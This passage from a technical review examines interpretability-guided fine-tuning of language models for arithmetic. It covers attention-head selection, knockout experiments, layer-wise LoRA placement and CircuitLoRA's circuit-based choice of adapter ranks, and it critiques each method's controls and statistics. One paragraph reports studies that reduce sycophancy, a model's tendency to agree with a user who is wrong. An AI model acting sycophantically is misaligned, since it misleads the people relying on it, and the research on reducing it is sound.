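The chosen heads beat the random ones by 0.9 and 1.7 points in two models and trailed by 0.8 in the third, about what chance would produce. The choice of heads seems to have mattered more on MATH, where the chosen heads led by 2.3 and 2.6 points in the smaller models but trailed by 1.0 in the largest.

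This comparison probably understates the effect of choosing heads. The rest of the model, including the MLP layers, appears to be trained in every column, because the model still learns in the column where attention is frozen entirely. If training the MLP layers can produce most of the improvement, the choice of heads hardly matters. In their main experiment, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues trained only the 32 heads.

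Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B and tested it on the same four mathematics datasets. Their standard method trains a random selection of heads and MLP channels (hidden units), which make up 0.81% of the model. It scored 44.3 on GSM8K, compared with 44.0 for LoRA and 47.5 for full fine-tuning. On SVAMP it scored 61.8, within a point of full fine-tuning. Training a random selection of less than 1% of the model can therefore achieve most of what full fine-tuning does. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 27.4 that Zhang and colleagues report, because the training data differ and half of the weights that Yang and colleagues trained are in MLP layers.

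Yang and colleagues also found that, with the same number of trainable weights, training output matrices gave better results than training query, key or value matrices. Half of the weights in Precise SFT are query and key weights, which only control which tokens a head attends to, so there may be a better way to allocate 67 million trainable weights, even within the same heads.

But there is also evidence that the choice of heads can make a difference. *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains two of the 16 heads in each transformer block of models that handle images and text. When the researchers replaced the chosen pairs with random ones, the models improved less on the new task. However, the tasks in that paper have little in common with arithmetic.

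Zhang and colleagues didn't test LoRA either. A LoRA correction of rank 64 on every attention matrix would have almost exactly as many trainable weights as their 32 heads. Without a comparison to LoRA or to a random set of heads, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from training these particular heads and how much from training only a small part of the model.

### Full fine-tuning at the same settings

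Zhang and colleagues gave full fine-tuning the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data as the 32 heads. The learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, is ordinary for full fine-tuning of a model this size, but the best setting for 67 million weights may not be the best for 6.7 billion. Adam moves each weight by roughly the same amount at each update, however many weights are being trained. The distance the model moves from where it started grows with the square root of the number of weights, so training a hundred times as many moves it about ten times as far. A lower learning rate would shorten that distance and might have prevented some of the forgetting.

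Yang and colleagues chose the settings separately for each method. In their experiments on LLaMA2-7B, full fine-tuning averaged 72.9 over seven mathematics tests, compared with 72.0 for the random selection and 70.4 for LoRA. With Llama3-8B, the random selection averaged 79.6 and full fine-tuning 77.7. Training a small part of a model does not seem to consistently teach it more mathematics than training the whole.

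Full fine-tuning brought LLaMA2-7B to 47.5 on GSM8K in Yang and colleagues' experiments but only to 24.6 in Zhang and colleagues'. Better training data may account for most of that gap, but the method still beat only a weak version of full fine-tuning. Training the full model at several learning rates would make the comparison more convincing, because it would show whether any of them reaches 27.4 on GSM8K while keeping MMLU near 46.

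### Less forgetting from fewer changes

The general scores are the best part of the result. They may be good simply because training only 1% of a model's weights, whichever 1% it is, gives less opportunity to damage the model.

The runs with more trainable parts mostly fit this. MMLU is 46.4 with 32 heads, 45.2 with three MLP layers added, 43.9 with all the MLP layers added and 40.5 with the whole model. The smaller runs fit less well. Training only eight heads gave 45.1, which is lower than both the 32-head run and the model before fine-tuning, which scored 46.0. Training 64 heads also gave a lower score than training 32 heads plus an MLP layer, even though it involves fewer weights. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a one-point difference between two fixed models is a little more than chance alone would usually produce. But it could easily come from variation between training runs, which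 Zhang and colleagues didn't measure.

Yang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training randomly selected individual weights of Llama3-8B, making up 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the model, on 10,000 mathematics problems. This did better than full fine-tuning on the harder mathematics tests and on tests of common sense, which the training data did not cover. Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern with their 32 heads, but Yang and colleagues' method did not require finding arithmetic heads first.

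The number of trained weights can't be the whole explanation. LoRA trained equally few weights in the same experiment and scored lower on common sense than full fine-tuning. In another comparison, after training on arithmetic, Llama3-8B scored 32.1 on common sense with LoRA and 42.3 with the random selection of MLP channels, again with similar numbers of trainable weights. Biderman and colleagues, however, found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, so which method forgets less probably depends on the data and settings. In the experiments on image-and-text models, training all 16 heads in each block preserved general knowledge slightly better than training the chosen two, which also suggests that the number of trained weights isn't the only factor.

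So it matters how a method changes the weights as well as how many it changes. Arithmetic heads may still be unusually safe to train because the model rarely uses them for anything else. The knockout test on humanities questions gives that idea a little support, since removing the heads lowered the score by only 0.3 points. But most heads may matter just as little for those questions. If training 32 random heads also left MMLU at about 46, we would have no reason to think that choosing heads by their ranking prevents forgetting.

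### Word problems only

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the models on word problems from the same four collections. They did not check whether training made the models better at completing the simple calculation sentences, and they did not test bare sums such as "281 + 135 =". The improvement may therefore have little to do with calculation.

Much of the 20-point gain on AddSub could come from learning the expected answer format. Before fine-tuning, the 7B model scored 30.5 on AddSub, which needs only addition and subtraction, and 65.4 on SingleEq, which includes other operations. The 13B model shows a similar gap, with scores of 33.7 and 76.6. A model that can't add would do badly on both, so the low AddSub scores are more likely due to how the model lays out its answers to those questions or how the scoring program reads them. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned versions of LLaMA2-7B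 all scored about 91 on AddSub and 94 to 97 on SingleEq, so the AddSub problems aren't especially hard for this model.

Zhang and colleagues also don't explain how they separated the training problems from the test problems in AddSub and SingleEq. The original releases of both datasets use cross-validation, in which every problem is a test problem at some stage, rather than a fixed split. The final scores are too modest to suggest that the model had simply memorized the test questions, and the gain is also large on GSM8K, which has a fixed test set.

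To find out what the heads learned, one could measure accuracy on sums presented without a word problem, before and after training, and knock out the 32 heads again in the trained model. Accuracy on these sums should improve if the heads had become better at passing operands to the MLP layers, but only GSM8K accuracy would improve if they had learned a style of answering.

### Age of the result and later uses

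Zhang and colleagues presented these experiments in a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, using LLaMA2 models from 2023. GSM8K scores have since risen a lot. Among small models, Yang and colleagues got Llama3-8B to 65.8 by training 0.7% of its weights, and Llama-3.1-8B scored between 62 and 65 with all six training methods in the main comparison by Chen and colleagues. The leading models now solve nearly all of GSM8K. LLaMA2-7B had a lot left to learn from a few thousand worked examples, since its score rose from 14.6 to 27.4. A model already trained on many such examples would probably gain less from training the same 32 heads, but no one seems to have tested this.

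No one appears to have published a replication of the arithmetic experiment either. The later uses of the recipe concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Supervised pinpoint tuning, a related method, finds heads by path patching and trains only those. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses it as a comparison on a model with 576 heads. Training the top 32 reduced sycophancy from 24% to 3% on one test and from 26.6% to 19.0% on another, though the second drop could be chance (p = 0.10).

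That experiment includes a random set of 32 heads, but again only for a knockout. Setting the chosen heads to zero left 43% of the answers sycophantic, while setting the random heads to zero left 59%. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) also uses pinpoint tuning as a comparison, with the top 48 heads, because the benefit of adding more begins to level off at around 32. Zhang and colleagues' GSM8K scores level off at the same number, which may reflect how little capacity these tasks need more than how many heads carry them out.

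## Adapters placed one layer at a time on two-digit arithmetic

In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou removed heads one at a time from the original Llama-7B to see which matter most for arithmetic, then trained adapters in one layer at a time to see where training helps. The most important heads were in layers 14 to 17, but training worked best in layers 1 to 9. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that the heads that drive arithmetic in LLaMA2 are also the ones worth training.

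### Removing one head at a time

Llama-7B has the same layout as LLaMA2-7B. Yu and Ananiadou tested it on 1,600 two-digit prompts covering the four operations, some with numerals and some with number words. They set all the weights of one head to zero, measured accuracy on every prompt, and did the same for each of the other 1,023 heads. The intact model got 74.8% right. For 976 of the heads, removal cost no more than 2 points, and only three heads cost 10 points or more. These are the five most damaging:

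| Head removed | All | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| 17.22 | 53.4 | 42.9 | 72.3 | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| 15.9 | 62.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| 14.19 | 62.7 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 51.3 | 13.8 |
| 15.23 | 68.1 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 43.8 |
| 16.1 | 68.7 | 91.6 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 47.1 |

The heads are partly specialized. Removing head 17.22 cuts the model's accuracy on addition by more than half but barely affects division, while removing head 14.19 mostly hurts division. Head 15.9 matters for both. Multiplication doesn't depend heavily on any of the five heads.

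Unlike a single round of path patching, this knockout also captures the effect of heads that contribute only through other heads. The top five heads are still in the middle layers, which is some reassurance about the LLaMA2 search. Division is an exception. On one prompt phrasing, removing head 3.3 lowered two-digit division accuracy from 48.6% to 31.4%, and removing head 1.29 lowered it to 38.8%.

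Setting a head to zero can also exaggerate its importance, because later layers may depend on its average output even when that output contains no information about the particular sum. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that other interventions might give different results.

Removing heads one at a time can also miss work that several heads share. In GPT-J, an older model with 448 heads, removing any one of the five most damaging heads lowered addition accuracy by no more than 3 points from 97%, although removing one of them cut subtraction accuracy from 78.6% to 41.8%. Addition in GPT-J still depends on heads. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that patching 20 of them together restored more than 80% of the effect of patching all 448, so the model can apparently still add when any one of the 20 is removed.

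### One, two and three digits

Yu and Ananiadou next compared problems of different lengths, using the head they considered most important for each operation. The table gives the drop in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy, so a drop from 78.9% to 35.6% on one-digit division appears as 54.9%.

| | Addition (17.22) | Subtraction (17.22) | Multiplication (20.18) | Division (14.19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
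| One digit | 46.5 | 62.2 | 6.8 | 54.9 |
| Two digits | 58.4 | 52.6 | 11.2 | 71.8 |
| Three digits | 52.5 | 56.9 | 8.1 | 53.2 |

The losses are similar at each length. Yu and Ananiadou infer that the heads store parameters for memorized one-digit facts, such as 5 + 2 = 7, which the model also needs for longer sums. Multiplication fits this pattern less well. On three-digit products, removing head 3.5 lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 25.9%, a relative fall of 21%, so head 20.18 isn't the most important one at every length.

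They also checked whether the heads only handle carrying. "15 + 32" needs no carry, but the 5 in the answer to "15 + 37" does. Removing the top head for addition reduced accuracy by 59.2% without a carry and by 57.1% with one. For subtraction, the losses were 49.8% and 65.5%, respectively. The heads clearly do more than carry, though the subtraction figures suggest that removing one does more harm when a digit depends on its neighbor.

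None of this shows that the heads store the facts. If a head only brought the operands to the last position, removing it would hurt sums of every length in the same way, with or without a carry. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) tested which components of GPT-J carry operands and which carry results. They patched between questions that had different operands but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If a component carries the answer, swapping its output between those two questions should do little. Patching the MLP layers around layer 20 had a large effect when the answers differed and a much smaller one when they matched. Patching the attention layers had about the same effect in both cases, as expected if they carry operands.

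Stolfo and colleagues patched whole attention layers in a different model, so their result doesn't rule out a memorized fact inside head 17.22. But in Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer reliably only at the last position from layer 16 onwards, where their circuit contains only MLP layers. So it is more likely that the heads supply the numbers, as they seem to in LLaMA2, and that later MLP layers compute the answer.

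### How head 17.22 affects the answer

Yu and Ananiadou traced the effect of head 17.22 to individual MLP neurons. Each neuron has a fixed vector $v$ and a coefficient $m$, which depends on the prompt, and it adds $mv$ to the residual stream. They scored a neuron by how much this addition raises the log-probability of the predicted token $w$:

$$\text{importance} = \log p(w \mid x + mv) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

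Here $x$ is the residual stream at the last position just before the MLP layer adds its output. They computed each neuron's score with and without head 17.22 and looked for the neurons whose scores changed most.

For "3 + 5 =", the neuron with the highest score is number 3,696 in layer 28. Its vector favors "8", "eight", "VIII" and the word for eight in several other languages. Removing head 17.22 cut this neuron's coefficient from 6.21 to 0.95 and made two other neurons that favor eight, in layers 19 and 25, much less active. The head therefore changes the answer largely by controlling how strongly these later neurons respond.

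Yu and Ananiadou repeated the analysis for every one-digit addition and subtraction. Disabling the 99 most important neurons for each problem reduced the model's accuracy to zero, while disabling all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 reduced it by only 3.9%. Keeping only the top ten still preserved about 62% of the accuracy. This evidence is a little circular, because they picked the neurons separately for each problem, and partly for pushing the model towards the token it predicts.

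The researchers also found 1,953 neurons in layers 0 to 15 whose vectors seem unrelated to numbers until an attention layer's value and output matrices transform them, after which they favor tokens such as "three" or "triple". Disabling these neurons lowered accuracy by 53.9%, compared with 2.6% for the same number of random neurons from the same layers. So an adapter in the early layers would have something useful to act on, since the model is still preparing its representations of the operands there.

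### Training 32 separate models

For the training experiment, Yu and Ananiadou made 32 copies of Llama-7B and added LoRA to one attention layer in each. They trained each copy on 18,000 two-digit calculations for up to four passes, choosing the best of three learning rates, and tested it on another 2,000. One adapter adds roughly a million weights, which is about 0.015% of the model's total and about half the number in a single attention head.

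The original model scored 62.96% on this test, and all 32 trained models did better. Adapters in layers 1 to 9 brought accuracy to about 90%. From layer 10 onwards, accuracy fell as the adapter was placed later, and the rate of decline changed at around layer 17. Layers 0 and 31 didn't follow the pattern of their neighbors. With 2,000 test questions, the standard error at 90% is about 0.7 points, so the results are weak evidence of which of layers 1 to 9 is best.

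Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to write negative numbers. The training and test sets include problems such as "3 − 5 = −2", which the original Llama handles badly. This may explain why it scored below the 74.8% it achieved in the knockout experiment. If it got every negative answer wrong and did as well as before on the rest, its lower score would imply that about 16% of the answers are negative. Learning them could then account for up to 16 of the 26 points that the layer-9 adapter gained. Scores for each operation, with negative answers counted separately, would show whether early adapters are also better at problems the original model could already sometimes solve.

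### Why early adapters might work better

Yu and Ananiadou propose that LoRA makes the late neurons that favor the right answer more active. An adapter in an early layer can influence more of the computation that activates them. They measured how much the coefficients of the most important neurons rose after training, averaged over each group of adapters:

| Position of adapter | Top 10 neurons | Top 20 | Top 30 | Top 50 |
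|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–9 | 59% | 57% | 49% | 42% |
| Layers 10–16 | 53% | 44% | 36% | 29% |
| Layers 17–30 | 28% | 14% | 11% | 2% |

The increases follow the same order as the accuracies. The pattern is less consistent for the example "3 + 5 =". An adapter in layer 9 raised the coefficient of the important neuron in layer 25 from 8.4 to 16.1, and the coefficient of the one in layer 19 from 3.8 to 9.2. But the coefficient of the neuron in layer 28, which had mattered most in the original model, fell from 6.2 to 3.6.

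Part of the pattern in the table reflects the order of the layers. An adapter in layer 20 can't change a neuron in layer 19, and that neuron's coefficient stayed at 3.8. Later adapters can affect fewer of the important neurons. It is also possible that any training that makes the model more likely to output "8" would make the neurons favoring "8" more active, whatever else it changed. To test whether amplification causes the improvement, one could return those neurons to their original coefficients in a trained model and see whether accuracy drops back to 63%.

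A pruning experiment gives the account some support. Yu and Ananiadou compared the original model with the layer-9 version, kept the 5% of neurons in layers 17 to 31 that mattered most for one-digit calculations, and removed the rest. They then trained a new adapter in layer 9. The pruned model scored 82.3%, compared with 89.3% without pruning and 17.1% when they kept a random 5% instead. So the adapter can get most of its benefit from a small set of neurons that the model already had.

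Stolfo and colleagues saw a related change in Pythia 2.8B, a smaller open model. After they fine-tuned it on three-operand questions until it answered about 40% correctly, the middle and late MLP layers gained a strong effect at the last position. This also suggests that learning arithmetic changes how late MLP layers contribute, but it gives no reason to prefer early adapters.

### The important layers and the best layers to train

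In this experiment, the layers with the most damaging heads were not the best layers to train. An adapter in layer 17 changes matrices that head 17.22 uses, so training could have improved that head directly. But the layer 17 adapter did less for overall accuracy than an adapter in layer 5, which leaves head 17.22 unchanged.

*All for One* (2025) describes a reduced version of the computation that keeps high accuracy on mental arithmetic even though its first layers do nothing specific to the prompt. The last token receives information from the other tokens in a few middle layers, and late layers compute the answer there. If Llama-7B is similar, adapters help most in its early layers even though those layers contribute little to each individual calculation before training.

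These results don't refute head-level training, because each adapter applied to a whole layer rather than to individual heads. Precise SFT can also change heads in several layers at once, which could matter a lot when heads specialize by operation. An adapter in layer 17 can change the main addition head but not the main division head, which is in layer 14 and has already run by then. An early adapter can improve the input to both. A fairer test would be to train heads 14.19, 15.9 and 17.22 together and compare them with three random heads from the same layers and three from layers 1 to 9.

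An early adapter may also depend on the same important heads. For example, it might make the second operand easier for head 17.22 to attend to, or give the head a cleaner copy to pass on. The knockouts would then have correctly identified the heads the model uses for arithmetic, even though the best way to improve them was to change their input. Removing head 17.22 again after training the layer-9 adapter would help test this, but Yu and Ananiadou don't report doing so.

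Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, ran that kind of check on a different task. Their models had to follow chains of assignments, such as K = apple, B = K, D = B, and say what D is. They trained a rank-8 adapter on the residual stream entering layer 14 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, with the original weights frozen. On chains of 24 lines, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 99%.

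The adapter works on each token separately, so only the frozen heads can move information along the chain. When Jin and colleagues removed ten heads that read the preceding line of a chain, accuracy in choosing between two possible answers fell from 89% to 53%, close to chance. Removing ten random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 83%. A small change in one layer can therefore produce a large improvement through later frozen heads.

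The adapter has to come early enough, though. Moving it from layer 20 to layer 21 cut the longest chain that Qwen3-8B could follow reliably from 20.5 lines to 5.2. In Llama-7B the decline was gradual and began at layer 10, when all five of the most damaging heads were still in later layers, so feeding those heads better input can't be the whole explanation. An adapter in layer 10 may have too few layers left to prepare that input, or it may miss earlier heads that matter for division.

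The best layer to train can depend on the task. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained adapters on single MLP layers of Gemma 3 12B. One task gave the model inputs and outputs of a function with a made-up name and tested whether it could describe the function. When the function was 3x + 2, layer 2 worked best and late layers did poorly. For a task about whether the model takes risks, layer 22 worked best.

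In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one complete transformer layer at a time in seven Qwen models. Training the middle layers improved mathematical reasoning the most, and training layers near either end helped much less. The Llama experiment used a different model, task and training method, and trained different parts of the layer, so it's hard to say which difference explains the opposite result.

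When a test lets a model write out its reasoning, the gain from training at one layer may have little to do with where the model calculates. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector added to the output of one layer at a time, and many layers gave similar gains on mathematics benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the original model and full training. That vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt instead raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

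## CircuitLoRA and the layers where arithmetic circuits change

CircuitLoRA puts a LoRA adapter in every layer of a model and gives the adapters in five layers a higher rank. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose these layers by training the model once and finding where its arithmetic circuit had changed most. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, the method reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when the higher-rank adapters went into five random layers.

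### How EAP-IG scores a connection

Wang and colleagues treat the heads and MLP layers as the nodes of a circuit and the connections between them as its edges. Along an edge, a later component reads what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Every component reads the sum of everything written before it, so each component has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in it, counting a head's query, key and value inputs as separate destinations. Counted the same way, Pythia-1.4B, the small open model in most of Wang and colleagues' experiments, has about 230,000.

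Patching that many edges one at a time would take too long. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, estimates the effect of patching all of them from a handful of runs. The score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$\left|\,(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)\right|$$

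Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the normal prompt and $z'_u$ is its output on an altered one. The vectors $x$ and $x'$ represent the tokens of the two prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The first factor measures how much the signal on the edge changes between the prompts, and the second measures how sensitive the loss is to such a change.

The simpler method that EAP-IG replaces takes the gradient only at the normal prompt, where it can be zero even if the edge matters. EAP-IG averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts, and both papers use $m = 5$. In an invented example with single numbers instead of vectors, $u$ outputs 3 on the normal prompt and 1 on the altered one. The gradients at the five blends are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the last blend is the normal prompt itself. The average is 0.3, so the edge scores $|(1-3)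 \times 0.3| = 0.6$, while the simpler method would give it zero.

Wang and colleagues keep the top 5% of edges as the circuit. They test its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains when all the other edges carry signals from the altered prompt. Faithfulness was above 70% on every task, before and after training. For addition and subtraction, the altered prompt changes the operation, for example from "12 + 7" to "12 − 7". As with other forms of patching, an edge that carries the 12 in the same way on both prompts scores zero.

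### Edges changed more than nodes

Pythia-1.4B was bad at these tasks before training. It solved 46.9% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 100 and only 9.9% with numbers up to 500. Wang and colleagues made a separate set of 5,000 problems for each limit (100, 200, 300, 400 and 500). Their other four tasks were:

- multiplication and division (2,000 problems)
- continuing an arithmetic or geometric sequence, such as 26, 66, 106, 146 (5,000)
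- finding a least common multiple, such as that of 200 and 400 (2,500)
- working out the next value of a linear function, such as y = 5x + 201 (5,000)

They trained on 80% of each set and used the rest both to find circuits and to measure accuracy.

During training they extracted the circuit at successive checkpoints and counted how many nodes and edges had entered or left it since the previous one. Their change rate is the average of these counts as a share of the original circuit:

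$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,N}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of nodes (or edges) that changed between checkpoint $i-1$ and checkpoint $i$, and $N$ is the number in the original circuit.

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, and both rates fell during training. For addition and subtraction, the edges that appeared or disappeared were mostly in the middle layers. For the other tasks, the later layers changed more.

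Edges also changed more than nodes in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, when Wang and colleagues trained them on addition and subtraction. OPT-6.7B changed the most. In Pythia-1.4B, the pattern held for full fine-tuning and for two alternatives to LoRA: AdaLoRA, which moves rank between matrices during training, and IA3, which learns only scaling factors.

Some of this difference comes from the counting method. A head stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. If a head has ten edges in the circuit, loses five and gains five others, that counts as ten edge changes and no node changes. By the estimate above, the top 5% of edges in Pythia-1.4B would number more than 11,000 among about 400 nodes, so few nodes could drop out. An edge that leaves the circuit and comes back at the next checkpoint also counts as two changes.

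A tiny change in score can move an edge near the 5% cutoff into or out of the circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the prompts used to find a circuit while leaving the model unchanged. On average, two circuits from the same model shared only 56% of the edges found in either. These circuits were much smaller than Wang and colleagues', often with fewer than 30 edges, and Wang and colleagues probably used the same prompts at every checkpoint. The edge changes Wang and colleagues found are therefore unlikely to be mostly this kind of noise, but comparing two circuits from one untrained model would give a useful baseline change rate.

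*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but milder pattern. It compares three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts that contradict a fact the model knows. The overlap between the two versions was 0.60 to 0.82 for the most important heads and 0.39 to 0.61 for the top 50 edges, but the rankings of all edges before and after tuning were closely correlated (0.69 to 0.72). Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning adjusts the strength of an existing circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues describe the result of arithmetic training as a new circuit. The tasks are very different, so both could be right.

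### What stable nodes mean for choosing heads

Heads are nodes, so these results are mildly encouraging for Precise SFT. If the important heads are mostly the same before and after training, picking them beforehand won't miss many that become important later.

The edge changes aren't evidence against training selected heads either, because an edge has no weights of its own. It depends on what one component writes and how a later component reads it, so training head 12.22 can change any edge into or out of that head. Training the head can also alter the signals that pass between frozen MLP layers, but not how one layer reads another's output. If arithmetic training mainly needs to adjust connections between MLP layers, training heads alone would be a poor method. Wang and colleagues don't break down the changed edges by type, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

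A node's stability is also weak evidence that it is specific to arithmetic. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG to find the most important heads and MLP layers for six tasks, including addition, in five models. The circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. Much of the overlap came from MLP layers, and in Llama-3.2-3B the few heads that all the tasks shared had general-purpose roles. Nodes that matter for nearly every task would stay in the circuit through arithmetic training too, even if they were not the best ones to train.

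### From edge changes to adapter ranks

CircuitLoRA uses the edge changes to choose layers:

1. Find the circuit in the original model.
2. Fine-tune the model on the task and find the circuit again.
3. Compute how much each edge's score changed, combine the changes into a score for each layer, and pick the five layers with the highest scores.
4. Go back to the original model and train it with LoRA, using rank 32 in those five layers and rank 8 in the others.

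Wang and colleagues don't specify how they combine the edge changes in the third step. An edge usually joins two different layers, so a change could count towards the layer that writes, the layer that reads, or both. If a head in layer 10 starts to affect the MLP in layer 15, these rules could favor different layers.

CircuitLoRA is much less selective than Precise SFT because it adapts every attention head and MLP layer. The reported numbers of trainable parameters match adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices in Pythia-1.4B's 24 layers. These adapters have about 10 million trainable weights, or 0.72% of the total, and roughly half of them are in the five chosen layers.

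### Results against random layers

The table gives accuracy for Pythia-1.4B in percent. The last two columns use the same ranks and number of trainable weights, but in the last one the five rank-32 layers are chosen at random.

| Task | Untrained | Full fine-tuning | LoRA rank 8 | LoRA rank 16 | CircuitLoRA | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add/subtract to 100 | 46.9 | 96.8 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 95.7 |
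| Add/subtract to 200 | 24.9 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 87.3 |
| Add/subtract to 300 | 18.3 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| Add/subtract to 400 | 12.2 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 73.3 |
| Add/subtract to 500 | 9.9 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 63.7 |
| Multiply/divide | 39.75 | 95.75 | 94.25 | 95.50 | 96.00 | 95.50 |
| Sequences | 15.7 | 91.5 | 79.6 | 83.4 | 92.2 | 81.7 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
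| Linear functions | 32.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 99.4 | 97.7 |
| Weights trained | – | 100% | 0.44% | 0.88% | 0.72% | 0.72% |

CircuitLoRA beat the random layers on all nine tests, by an average of 4.0 points. The margin on addition and subtraction grew with the size of the numbers, from 1.2 points for numbers up to 100 to 6.9 for numbers up to 500. On multiplication and division, the margin was half a point, or two of the 400 test problems.

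Wang and colleagues emphasize that CircuitLoRA improves on standard LoRA by an average of 2.46%. This is the gap in percentage points between CircuitLoRA and LoRA at rank 16, which trains slightly more weights. Without the sequence task, the average gap falls to 1.7 points.

The extra weights helped very little in random layers. Compared with rank 8 everywhere, raising five random layers to rank 32 added 0.4 points on average, while raising the five chosen layers added 4.4.

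Wang and colleagues also tested a larger version, with rank 64 in the chosen layers. They say the other layers have rank 32, but the reported parameter count fits rank 16. This version again beat its random control on every test, by 2.4 points on average, and beat or tied LoRA at rank 32.

### How strong the comparison is

The random control makes this better evidence that choosing where to train helps than anything in the Precise SFT experiments. The main doubt is that the chosen layers had their own learning rates, which varied by task, while ordinary LoRA used $3 \times 10^{-4}$ almost throughout. On sequences, where CircuitLoRA gained most, the smaller version trained the chosen layers at $6 \times 10^{-4}$. Wang and colleagues don't state the rate for the random layers. If it was $3 \times 10^{-4}$, some of the gap between the last two columns comes from the higher learning rate rather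 than a better choice of layers.

With the larger adapters, the random version scored 64.2% on the hardest sums, which use numbers up to 500. This is slightly below plain rank-8 LoRA, which trains less than a third as many weights. The extra capacity may do harm in the wrong layers, the learning rate may have been wrong for it, or the run may have been unlucky.

Repeated runs would help rule that out. Wang and colleagues describe each accuracy as the mean of five runs with different seeds, but the numbers look like single runs. With 400 test problems in multiplication and division, the score from one run can only be a multiple of 0.25%, whereas a mean of five could be any multiple of 0.05%. All nine fine-tuned versions scored a multiple of 0.25%, which would happen by chance about once in two million times if the scores were means of five runs. They also give no error bars. On numbers up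 to 300, the lead of 5.2 points over random layers is nearly three times the standard error from having 1,000 test problems, but that standard error leaves out variation between training runs. CircuitLoRA's wins in all 18 comparisons with random layers across the two sizes are more reassuring.

Wang and colleagues chose the layers using the same problems on which they measured accuracy. This probably matters little, since a list of five layers can't hold much information about individual problems. However, they don't mention using separate problems to tune the learning rates, and tuning the rates on the test problems could have raised CircuitLoRA's scores.

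For addition and subtraction, five random middle layers would be a harder control, since most of the edge changes were there. If they did as well as the layers chosen by circuit analysis, giving the middle layers more rank would work without that analysis. Early layers would be worth testing too, because Yu and Ananiadou got their best results from adapters in layers 1 to 9 of Llama-7B.

Placement doesn't always matter this much in supervised fine-tuning. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained a small number of individual entries in LoRA's $B$ matrices, selected either by their gradients or at random. After supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 61.9% to 62.1% with gradient-selected entries and 61.6% with random ones. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the same model reached about 64% with gradient-selected entries but only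 9.8% with random ones, compared with 9.5% before training. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to the gradients, which keep pointing in much the same direction during supervised fine-tuning, so almost any set of entries can learn from them. Their random entries were spread across all the layers, while CircuitLoRA's control concentrated the extra weights in five, which may be why random placement did worse in the CircuitLoRA experiment.

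Wang and colleagues trained a separate CircuitLoRA model for each task and scored it only on new problems of the same kind. They did not test general ability before or after training with a benchmark such as MMLU. The appendices add other number ranges, models and training methods, but no tests outside mathematics. The appendices also report no CircuitLoRA accuracies for GPT-Neo-2.7B or OPT-6.7B, so the evidence that the method improves accuracy comes only from Pythia-1.4B.

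### Two-step arithmetic

Wang and colleagues also tried problems such as "(61 − 45) × 45 =", which combine two of the earlier tasks. To test whether the circuits for the two parts could stand in for the circuit of the whole, they merged the addition and subtraction circuit with the multiplication and division circuit, then compared the result with a circuit found on the two-step problems. These shared 470 of their 1,000 highest-scoring edges, compared with 357 for the two circuits that were merged.

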